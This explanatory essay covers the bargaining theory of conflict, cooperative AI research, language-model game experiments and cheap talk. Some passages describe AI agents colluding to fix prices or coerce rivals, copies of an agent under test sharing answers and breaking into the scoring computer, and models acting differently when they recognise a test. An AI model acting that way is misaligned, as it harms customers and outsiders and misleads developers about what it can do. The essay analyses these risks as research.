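Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them can't be held to a deal. Suppose A and B dispute something that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war would have a one-time cost of 10 for each side, and the winner would take the whole yield for every remaining year. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war fought this year but will have a 0.9 chance from next year on.

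By fighting now, B can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If they instead split every year's yield 60 to 40 in A's favour, B would get 400 and A would get 600, each 10 more than from a war now. But next year B could expect only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so A would have no reason to leave B more than 80 over the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B all of this year's yield, B would end up with only 180. B therefore attacks now, because A cannot bind itself to the 60–40 split that both would prefer.

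This is a simplified version of Fearon's account of preventive war. The declining side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. Fearon thinks this kind of reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, since Russian military power was growing and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. Similarly, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

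A large advantage from striking first can also make a deal unenforceable. In the earlier example with a single stake of 100, A might win with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then attack unless its share is at least 65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 55, so no split satisfies both. In general, no split works when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than the combined cost of fighting as a share of the stake. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been this large. He thinks it more plausible that smaller advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other causes of war more dangerous.

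Clifton discusses indivisible stakes as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of fighting. Suppose A and B are fighting over a holy site that only one of them can have. Whichever side goes without would rather fight. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of getting the site would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But the loser would get nothing and could still expect 50 (if A) or 30 (if B) from fighting, so the lottery works only if both can commit to its result. Fearon adds that states can usually pay each other or link one dispute to another. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

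### Demands that clash

The ability to make binding commitments can itself lead to a fight. Suppose that A and B are back in the original dispute, with A's chance of winning at 0.6 and no secrets between them. Each can stay flexible or bind itself in advance to a hard demand. A can commit to accepting no less than 65, and B can commit to conceding no more than 55. If both stay flexible, they settle on 60. With A's payoff first, the outcomes are these:

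| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| **A commits** | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

A gains 5 by committing if B stays flexible and loses 5 if B has also committed, so A should commit if it thinks B is more likely than not to stay flexible. The same is true of B. If each thinks this about the other, both commit and they fight, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

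An agent does even better if it commits first and the other side sees it, because the other side's best response is then to give way. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before they know what the other has done, a problem known as a commitment race. Clifton classes incompatible commitments as miscoordination, using the word more broadly than Hammond and colleagues, who reserve it for agents with identical objectives.

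If agents become better at proving things and keeping their word, hidden strength and unenforceable promises stop being problems, but agents can still make incompatible demands. One remedy is a ladder of conditional commitments, in which an agent commits to a demand and to another round of bargaining if the demands are incompatible. That round can fail in the same way, so it may need its own fallback.

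Another proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to limit the damage when bargaining fails. Designers would make an agent treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to its principal's real interests. An extorter could then threaten the harmless act instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried it out.

### Wanting the conflict itself

So far, A and B have cared only about their own gains and losses. A spiteful agent also values harm to the other side. Suppose that A and B each count a loss to the other as half as good as an equal gain to themselves. The 10 that A loses by fighting is then partly offset, for A, by the 10 that B loses, and the same is true for B. The bargaining range shrinks from between 50 and 70 to between about 57 and 63. If each counts the other's loss as equal to its own gain, only a deal at 60 remains, and neither side does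 worse by fighting than by accepting it.

Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, as are agents so unforgiving that they would rather punish a counterpart forever than accept a second-best settlement. He is more concerned about milder versions. These, like a taste for risk, leave less room for a deal and so make every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

AI systems could acquire spiteful preferences in training. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by lowering its own score, provided it lowers its opponents' scores more. Evolutionary biologists have used similar reasoning to explain spite in animals. An AI system that learns its preferences from human behaviour could also pick up biases that make people more quarrelsome than they would want to be on reflection.

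Clifton believes that his list of causes is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. His argument relies on a theorem about agents with no private information. If they can make conditional commitments and use a shared lottery, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. So when even the best equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must lack one of these abilities or have private information. If good equilibria exist and the agents still fight, either they failed to coordinate on one or at least one of them does not regard the conflict as a loss.

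A complete list of causes would not predict individual wars. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the dispute with a weak or strong A, for example, B makes the same low offer every time, and whether a fight follows depends on whether A is strong, which B could not have known. Fearon accepts that private information and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't.

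### Would alignment be enough?

If developers succeed in aligning each AI system with its principal, research on conflict between systems might add nothing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out what must be true for it to add something. They are concerned with unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that results from decisions none of the human principals would approve of after careful reflection. Their argument has two premises:

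1. Highly capable AI agents will not always avoid destructive conflict. This is true if there is sometimes no outcome that all of them prefer to the conflict, or if agents able to start a costly conflict may still be unable to avoid it.
2. Alignment does not make separate work on conflict redundant. This is true if aligned systems could still end up in unendorsed conflict, or if developers could make conflict less likely even among systems that are not aligned.

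The case for researching conflict separately from alignment depends on two premises. The first is that capable agents don't always avoid destructive conflict, since otherwise there would be no problem to work on. The second is that alignment is not both sufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict and necessary for reducing it. Otherwise, anyone worried about conflict should work on alignment. Even if both premises are true, the research could be a poor use of effort, for example because such conflicts are very unlikely.

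One objection is that agents clever enough to wage a catastrophic war could also avoid it. They could inspect copies of each other to learn how strong and determined the other side is. They could also merge by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. These methods would address hidden strength and unenforceable promises, Fearon's two main causes of war.

Clifton gives three reasons why agents might fail to avoid conflict by making themselves transparent to each other. Building a more transparent successor may take time, and an agent that stops to do it could fall fatally behind a rival. Agents may also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or examine each other's workings. An agent's willingness to fight may also depend on so many factors that others can discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computation,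 and it may be hard to check that the agent has disclosed everything. Even without these obstacles, agents could still make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

Two of these reasons apply mainly to an early period in which several AGIs are developing at once. They are compatible with the view that mature agents would rarely fight, but they show why agents might not mature in time to avoid a fight. The argument from computational limits applies to later periods too, but it is more speculative. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make things worse, because an agent whose threats are slightly more credible may make more of them, and some of those threats will fail and lead to a fight.

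It is harder to show that aligned systems could get into *unendorsed* conflict, in which an agent tries to do what its principal wants but does something the principal would have rejected on reflection. Suppose that B in the earlier example is an AI agent, perfectly aligned with its principal, that offers 50 and ends up fighting a strong A. The principal may regret the result but, knowing only what the agent knew, would have made the same offer. The conflict is therefore not unendorsed, and it doesn't show that alignment is insufficient.

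The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) describes two ways an aligned system could still end up in conflict. It might lack the abilities needed to cooperate, for example because its developers chose a design that makes credible commitments impossible. It might also misunderstand what its principal wants in a conflict, such as how much risk to take or which compromises to accept. The system might be unable to ask, because it has to decide too quickly or a catastrophe has cut it off from its overseers. Even if it could ask, their answers might be unreliable because its earlier advice had distorted their judgement.

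Clifton argues against leaving the whole problem to aligned AI systems, even if they will be better at research than people are. These systems need to start with reasonable ideas about bargaining, or they may lock in a disastrous commitment before they have thought the matter through. This argument supports some early work on how agents should make commitments, but gives less support to trying to solve the theory of bargaining in advance, which Clifton says may not be necessary.

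Even if developers fail to give a system the objectives they intended, they may still be able to keep spite or a taste for risk out of it, provided they change its training environment early enough. Clifton and colleagues consider research on where such preferences come from one of the two most promising directions; the other is work on bargaining by aligned systems.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

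Two sides may both want a fair deal and still disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over a stake of 100, equal shares would give each side 50. Equal gains would give A 60 and B 40, which is 10 more than each could expect from fighting. If B insists on equal shares and A insists on equal gains, they may fight, even though neither is greedy or dishonest.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with a game about two people who want to go to a concert together:

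| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players would rather go to a concert together than alone, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. They could choose using a welfare function, which scores each outcome by both players' payoffs. The utilitarian rule adds the payoffs and selects Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. The egalitarian rule compares the worse-off player's payoffs and selects Stravinsky, with 2 against 1. The Nash rule multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is 0 here. Both concerts score 4, but the rule selects a coin toss between them, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and scores 4.5.

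All three rules are impartial, because swapping the players' names does not change the score. Impartiality rules out some demands. For instance, no impartial rule would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. In symmetric games, every impartial rule would accept a fair coin toss, for example when the payoffs are 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky. Normative disagreement arises in asymmetric games, when principals have trained their agents to follow different reasonable rules.

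Rules that add or compare payoffs also need a common scale. Measuring the second player's payoffs in units a third as large would triple the numbers. The totals would then be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so the utilitarian choice would switch to Stravinsky. The Nash rule would still give the coin toss, which is one argument in its favour.

Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents could cooperate in such games. One of their methods trains an agent to follow a chosen welfare function and to punish partners that depart from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and another game with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated even with partners they had not trained with. In games with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that followed the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that followed a different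 one.

The more complex of these games is played on a grid where two kinds of coin appear. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. A player can collect a disagreement coin by itself if the coin is its own colour. Under the utilitarian rule, the players collect only cooperation coins. A rule that penalises inequality lets the player who gains less sometimes take a disagreement coin, which a utilitarian partner may mistake for cheating and punish.

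To reduce such failures, the researchers built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one rule. Each agent starts with one rule from its list and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following another rule on the list. It punishes only behaviour that none of the rules would justify. In the table below, a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

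| First player's rule | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequality-averse | Second player adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Adaptive** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation almost collapsed when the first player was utilitarian and the second was inequality-averse, with a score of only 0.12. When they swapped rules, the pair scored 0.92, probably because each player was then following the rule that favoured its partner, so neither asked for more than the other was ready to give. Disagreement about fairness thus seems to do most harm when each side holds the standard that suits it, as people in a dispute often do. Making only the second player adaptive raised the failing pair's score to 0.69, and making only the first adaptive raised it to 0.91.

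These agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and their designers had given them a short list of rules and a fixed procedure for switching between them. Real negotiators may lack these advantages. The method also doesn't help agents that agree about fairness but disagree about the facts.

Despite these advantages, a flexible player can do worse than a stubborn one. In the concert game, if the first player insists on Bach, a second player that is willing to follow either rule will end up at Bach every time. The first player then gets 4 and the second gets 1, so the first has gained by being stubborn.

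The second player can protect itself by refusing to adapt, but only by giving up some cooperation. Suppose it follows an egalitarian strategy that is part of an equilibrium in which the first player earns 2 a round. If the first player insists on the utilitarian rule, it can get no more than 2, because otherwise the egalitarian strategies would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get no more than 1, its payoff under the utilitarian rule. Two agents that cannot be exploited in this way will therefore get at most 2 and 1 when their rules clash, which is worse for one of them than either concert and no better for the other. If one agent is flexible enough to avoid this loss, the other has a reason to commit to its own preferred rule.

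## What makes rival agents cooperate, and who can be harmed by it

In the disputes between A and B, each side worked out what it stood to gain and acted accordingly. Language models don't always do this. Some cooperate when they would gain more by cheating, and others cheat even though cooperating would benefit them.

### How language models treat a rival

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt told each model how many rounds there would be and what both players had done so far. In the coordination games the models behaved much alike, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85 on how often players' choices matched. In ten games that test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's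 dilemma, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

The two ends of this range come from different tests. Nine of the larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents, once each per game. One such opponent always cooperates, and another copies the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). The other 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that returns cooperation looks more cooperative against friendlier opponents, although its own moves also affect what they do.

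Comparing how models respond to the same move is fairer. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time, Haiku 4.5 69 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is therefore real, but some of the 32-point gap between the two Claude models probably comes from the opponents they faced.

Models also differed in how they treated the last round. Nobody can punish a player for defecting in a known final round, so a selfish player should defect in it. If both players expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People still cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round. Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models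 may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they don't reason backward from the last round.

A model's successor may cooperate much more or much less. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent. A hospital that upgraded its buying agent could end up with a much tougher or softer negotiator without asking for one. Affonso finds that which company developed a model predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. But knowing the developer is of limited practical use, since OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5 to 54 per cent.

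### Long memories and fixed habits

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on remembering what the other player did. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer memory helps, using seven openly available models and four games. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another, and instructed them to maximise long-run reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

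Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as the models saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds, and in 21 per cent when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more at every history length.

Liu and colleagues think long histories reduce cooperation because one stray defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both stays in view for dozens of rounds. When they replaced the history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so length alone did not cause the decline. The decline was often smaller when the agents chose without first reasoning in writing.

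The team also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term gains. The examples all came from one game, but with 80 rounds in view, cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. This supports the idea that forward-looking reasoning protects against the decline. However, 98 per cent of the chosen examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

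High cooperation isn't always a response to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

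If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). If everyone gives a fair share of 2 per round, the pool reaches its target of 120 and each player keeps 20. The group therefore does best by giving nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above it.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. Four of the models gave roughly the fair share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where every contribution was wasted. The prompt may have encouraged this by calling the pool a "climate account" and twice hinting at an equal split, but neutral wording made little difference. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models gave less at zero risk. Even then, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify which choice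 paid better at a given risk, yet they hardly changed what they gave.

The models were also slow to adapt to their partners. Five scripted partners that always give nothing make the target unreachable, and five that always give 4 reach it by themselves. Contributions are wasted in both cases, but no model consistently stopped contributing. In groups that mixed two models, players that gave exactly the fair share left no margin for error, so the whole group could fail if a single partner held back in the last round.

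### What toy games can and cannot show

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that experiments of this kind can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are very simple, and the famous ones are probably described in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can alter the models' choices, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may also cooperate by mistake, which could falsely reassure its developers.

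How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated depended heavily on the setting. It cooperated 69 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. In a different experiment, it played similar games only once, was told to maximise its own points, and almost always defected. Neither result would help much in predicting how it would negotiate on behalf of a hospital over several months.

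Toy games are more useful for finding out what changes an agent's behaviour, because a researcher can alter one condition and keep the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues replaced the history but kept its length, and so learned something about the cause of the decline that would have been hard to learn by observing a real market. A toy game can also refute a general claim. For example, some models contribute even at zero risk, which shows that generous play need not be a response to the stakes.

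Tilli would rather have researchers study one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps promises that have become costly or whether it dislikes seeing others do well. They would then test how each property affects what happens when agents meet, and use whole games mainly to check their predictions. She concedes that this work might lose its value if researchers defined the properties badly or missed an important one.

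### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Since a model's willingness to cooperate can disappear with a new version or a new prompt, designers may do better to change the game so that even a selfish agent gains by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of doing this. It tested six models in every possible pairing or group, with each model instructed to maximise its own points. Without any of the four changes, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

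Their version of the prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Repetition** can make cooperation the better choice when the same two players meet repeatedly and neither knows which round will be the last. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player that defects first gains 1 at once, because it gets 3 instead of 2, but it loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 2. If each round has a probability δ of leading to another, a player can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, so cooperation is better when δ is above one half. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which means four more rounds on average. Their agents could see only the last three rounds, but the expected loss from even a three-round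 punishment is about 1.95, which exceeds the gain of 1.

**Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved, so a player that cheats one partner may be punished by the next. But punishing a cheat also means defecting, so an honest punisher can look like a cheat. One solution is to give everyone good standing at the start and take it away only from a player that defects against somebody in good standing. To apply this rule, players need to know both what their partner did and to whom. The researchers therefore tried two versions, one that showed only a partner's own past games and one that also showed the past games of the partner's partners.

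**Mediators.** Each player may hand its decision to a third party that has published its plan in advance. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate. If only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is safe because, against a partner that doesn't delegate, a player gets exactly what it would have got by defecting. Against a partner that does delegate, it gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. Such a mediator provides the conditional commitment that the hospital and its supplier would struggle to build themselves.

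**Contracts.** The players agree in advance on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose they sign a contract under which a player that defects against a cooperator must pay it 2. The payoffs become:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because 1 is the most a player can gain by defecting. The contract adds no money to the game, and if both players cooperate, neither pays anything. It takes effect only if both accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work which found that payments each player promises separately don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

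Tewolde and colleagues prove that these four mechanisms are equally capable in principle. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that delivers the better payoffs, provided that, with repetition and reputation, the game is likely enough to continue. The proof for reputation relies on the fuller records. But under all four mechanisms, players can still end up in an equilibrium where everyone defects and rejects any contract on offer.

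### Which mechanisms worked

The researchers also tested three other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2 and the other earns that price minus $2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

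The agents had to design the terms of the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a version, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
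| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, and mediators came second. One good proposal was often enough, since the other agents could recognise it and vote for it. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B lowered the score for mediators because they often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better.

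Repetition helped much less when partners changed. The average fell from 0.59 to 0.32, or to 0.23 with the fuller records, and in the traveller's dilemma the benefit almost disappeared. The models rarely rewarded good behaviour towards others. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against one that had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. The fuller records should have helped players to tell punishers from cheats but seem to have confused the models, though the difference between the two versions is small compared with the variation between games.

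This is a problem for open markets, where agents will often deal with strangers. People seem to manage better. In one earlier experiment, which had a rather different set-up, they gave more when a third party would reward them than when the person they had helped would.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition among the models, starting with equal numbers of each and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. The team didn't run this simulation for reputation. The result is encouraging because it suggests that commercial pressure need not destroy cooperation if the rules are right. But the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models, none of them trained to exploit the rules.

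Competition had less predictable effects in the catastrophe game of Huynh and colleagues. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so a player that gives less always keeps, on average, at least as much as the others. When groups were formed at random from a population of 30, selection favoured a model that gave exactly the fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high.

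Contracts and mediators also depended on the experimental software, which collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan. Outside the laboratory, agents need a court, a platform or some other enforcer they trust to do this. Repeated interaction can support cooperation without an enforcer, but it works best between partners that expect to keep meeting.

A contract also doesn't guarantee a fair result. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each averaged more than 1.6, above the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude's score varied widely between runs, so it may not be typical, but the researchers describe the model as sometimes too nice under contracts.

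### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them exclude outsiders, coerce each other and collude. This is the most serious criticism of cooperative AI, and it appeared in the programme's founding paper.

In CoopEval's version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers "cooperate" by keeping their price at $5 when competition would push it down to $2. With contracts, the average payoff rose from 2.19 to 4.13. The sellers are better off, but their customers, who aren't part of the game, would call this price-fixing.

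The glove market could go the same way. Suppose two suppliers, which both break even at $80 a case, bid for the hospital's order. If both bid $99, they split the order and each gains an average of $9.50 per case ordered. If one bids $98, it wins the whole order and gains $18 a case, so each is tempted to undercut the other until the price is close to $80. Suppose the suppliers' agents then secretly agree that whichever supplier undercuts must pay the other $10 a case. Undercutting now yields only $8, so both bid $99. The same kind of contract produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it works equally well here because it depends only on the suppliers' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the danger and recommend using their research with caution.

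Repetition can make coercion possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first player announces that it will defect in every third round and expects the second player to cooperate throughout. If the second player ever refuses, the first will defect forever. The second player's average payoff is about 1.33 a round if it submits and 1 if it refuses, while the first averages about 2.33 if the second submits. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the second player does best to submit. The first player is exploiting the second with the same threat of permanent defection that supported equal cooperation before. Designers can't simply forbid such threats, because repetition wouldn't sustain cooperation without some form of punishment.

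Exclusion can be harder to notice because the agents inside the group may treat each other well. A network of suppliers and hospitals might deal only with agents that other members have vouched for. This protects them from cheats but also shuts out honest newcomers that have had no chance to build a record. The founding paper gives harsher examples, including criminals who use online reputation systems to trade with each other and nations whose unity makes them more dangerous to their rivals.

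### Collusion that nobody designed

Agents can collude even without a contract. Affonso cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude without being programmed to. Developers therefore can't reliably prevent collusion just by withholding tools for cooperation.

Agents could also collude against their own developer. Suppose a company tests many copies of an agent, each meant to work alone, and the copies find a shared folder where they can leave messages. They could share answers or work together to break into the computer that holds the scoring program.

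If the test doesn't rank the copies against each other, each copy loses little by helping the others, so they may not need contracts or mediators to work together. The developer would then overestimate what a single agent can do. If the computer belonged to another company, that company would be harmed too, although it had no part in the test.

### Does the programme have an answer?

In her article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli lists properties of AI agents that researchers should study, including coerciveness, deception and the ability to judge which coalition to join. She says that whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is used. If a risky property is commercially valuable, she thinks the practical question may be how to limit the harm after companies have deployed agents that have it.

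The Foundation's stated policy of preferring broadly beneficial capabilities is useful in clear cases. It would favour research on detecting lies over research on telling convincing ones. The policy gives much less guidance on binding commitments, which are central to the programme, because a reliable way to enforce contracts is as useful to two colluding suppliers as it is to a supplier and a hospital. Examining the tool won't show who will use it.

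Supporters could also argue that gains in coercive skill partly cancel out. If every agent gets better at both making and resisting threats, the balance of power may hardly change, while everyone benefits from better cooperation. This is plausible among agents of similar ability, but a customer whose agent is much weaker could still be harmed, as could an outsider who has no part in the agents' dealings.

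A more promising answer is to consider whom an agreement harms. A platform that enforces contracts between agents could refuse those that fix prices and let people object to contracts that affect them. Researchers could add a customer to the traveller's dilemma and count that customer's losses against the sellers' gains. A mechanism that helped the sellers only by raising prices would then no longer look like a success. The criticism is therefore a strong reason to change what the programme measures, but a weaker reason to abandon the research, because agents can already collude without it and the people who have to stop them need to understand how.

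## Shared understanding: when agents with different objectives can believe each other

Agents that want to settle something by talking must be able to exchange messages, mean the same things by them, and have reason to believe each other. Suppose the supplier's agent tells the hospital's agent that a flu wave is coming and the hospital will need 800 cases of gloves next month. A common message format lets the hospital's agent read the message, and a shared vocabulary ensures that both agents mean the same kind of case. The hospital's agent still has to decide whether to believe a company that profits from selling gloves. B faced the same problem when A claimed to be strong.

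Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions economists have sometimes made, that such talk generally leads to efficient results and that nobody should ever believe it.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the hospital's storeroom holds 1,000 cases. The supplier's agent sees orders from the whole region and knows exactly how many cases the hospital will need, while the hospital considers every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. Let x be the need and a the order, both as shares of the storeroom's capacity. The hospital's loss is (a − x)², so the hospital wants to order exactly what it needs. The supplier's loss is (a − x − b)², so the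 supplier wants the order to exceed the need by b. Both sides know b, which in this example is 0.05, or 50 cases.

The supplier can't credibly report the exact need. If the hospital believed every number, the supplier would add 50 to it. If the hospital then subtracted 50, the supplier would add 100. But the supplier can credibly report a range:

| True need (cases) | Supplier's message | Hospital's order (cases) |
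|---|---|---|
| 0 to 133 | "low" | 67 |
| 133 to 467 | "medium" | 300 |
| 467 to 1,000 | "high" | 733 |

The hospital orders the midpoint of the range it hears. Suppose the true need is 460, so the supplier would like an order of 510. Saying "medium" would get it an order 210 below that, and saying "high" would get it one 223 above, so it truthfully says "medium". Vague messages are believable because the supplier can't use them to exaggerate slightly.

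At each cut between two ranges, the supplier must be indifferent between the two messages, so the order it wants must lie halfway between the two resulting orders. If the range below the cut has length ℓ and the range above has length ℓ′, the halfway point is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 above the cut. The supplier wants an order b above the cut, so ℓ′ − ℓ = 4b, and each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

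With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467.

Two ranges are possible only if b is below 0.25. Suppose the supplier wants more than 250 extra cases and there is a single cut at c cases. The two orders would be c/2 and (c + 1,000)/2, and their midpoint is c/2 + 250. At the cut, the supplier wants more than c + 250, which is above the midpoint, so it would rather say "high". This is true wherever the cut is, so the hospital learns nothing from the message.

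Even with a small bias, the hospital may learn nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the supplier learns the need, both sides expect to do best with as many ranges as possible. In the example, three ranges reduce the hospital's average loss from 0.083 to 0.016.

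The hospital's distrust also hurts the supplier. The supplier's average loss with three ranges is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the hospital could rely on exact and truthful reports. The supplier would therefore commit to honest reporting if it could.

Cheap talk works here because the supplier doesn't want a wildly wrong order either. It can't work when the sender wants the same response whatever the facts are. For example, the supplier wants a higher price whether its costs are high or low, so the hospital learns nothing about those costs from the supplier's unsupported statements.

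### What makes more of the truth believable

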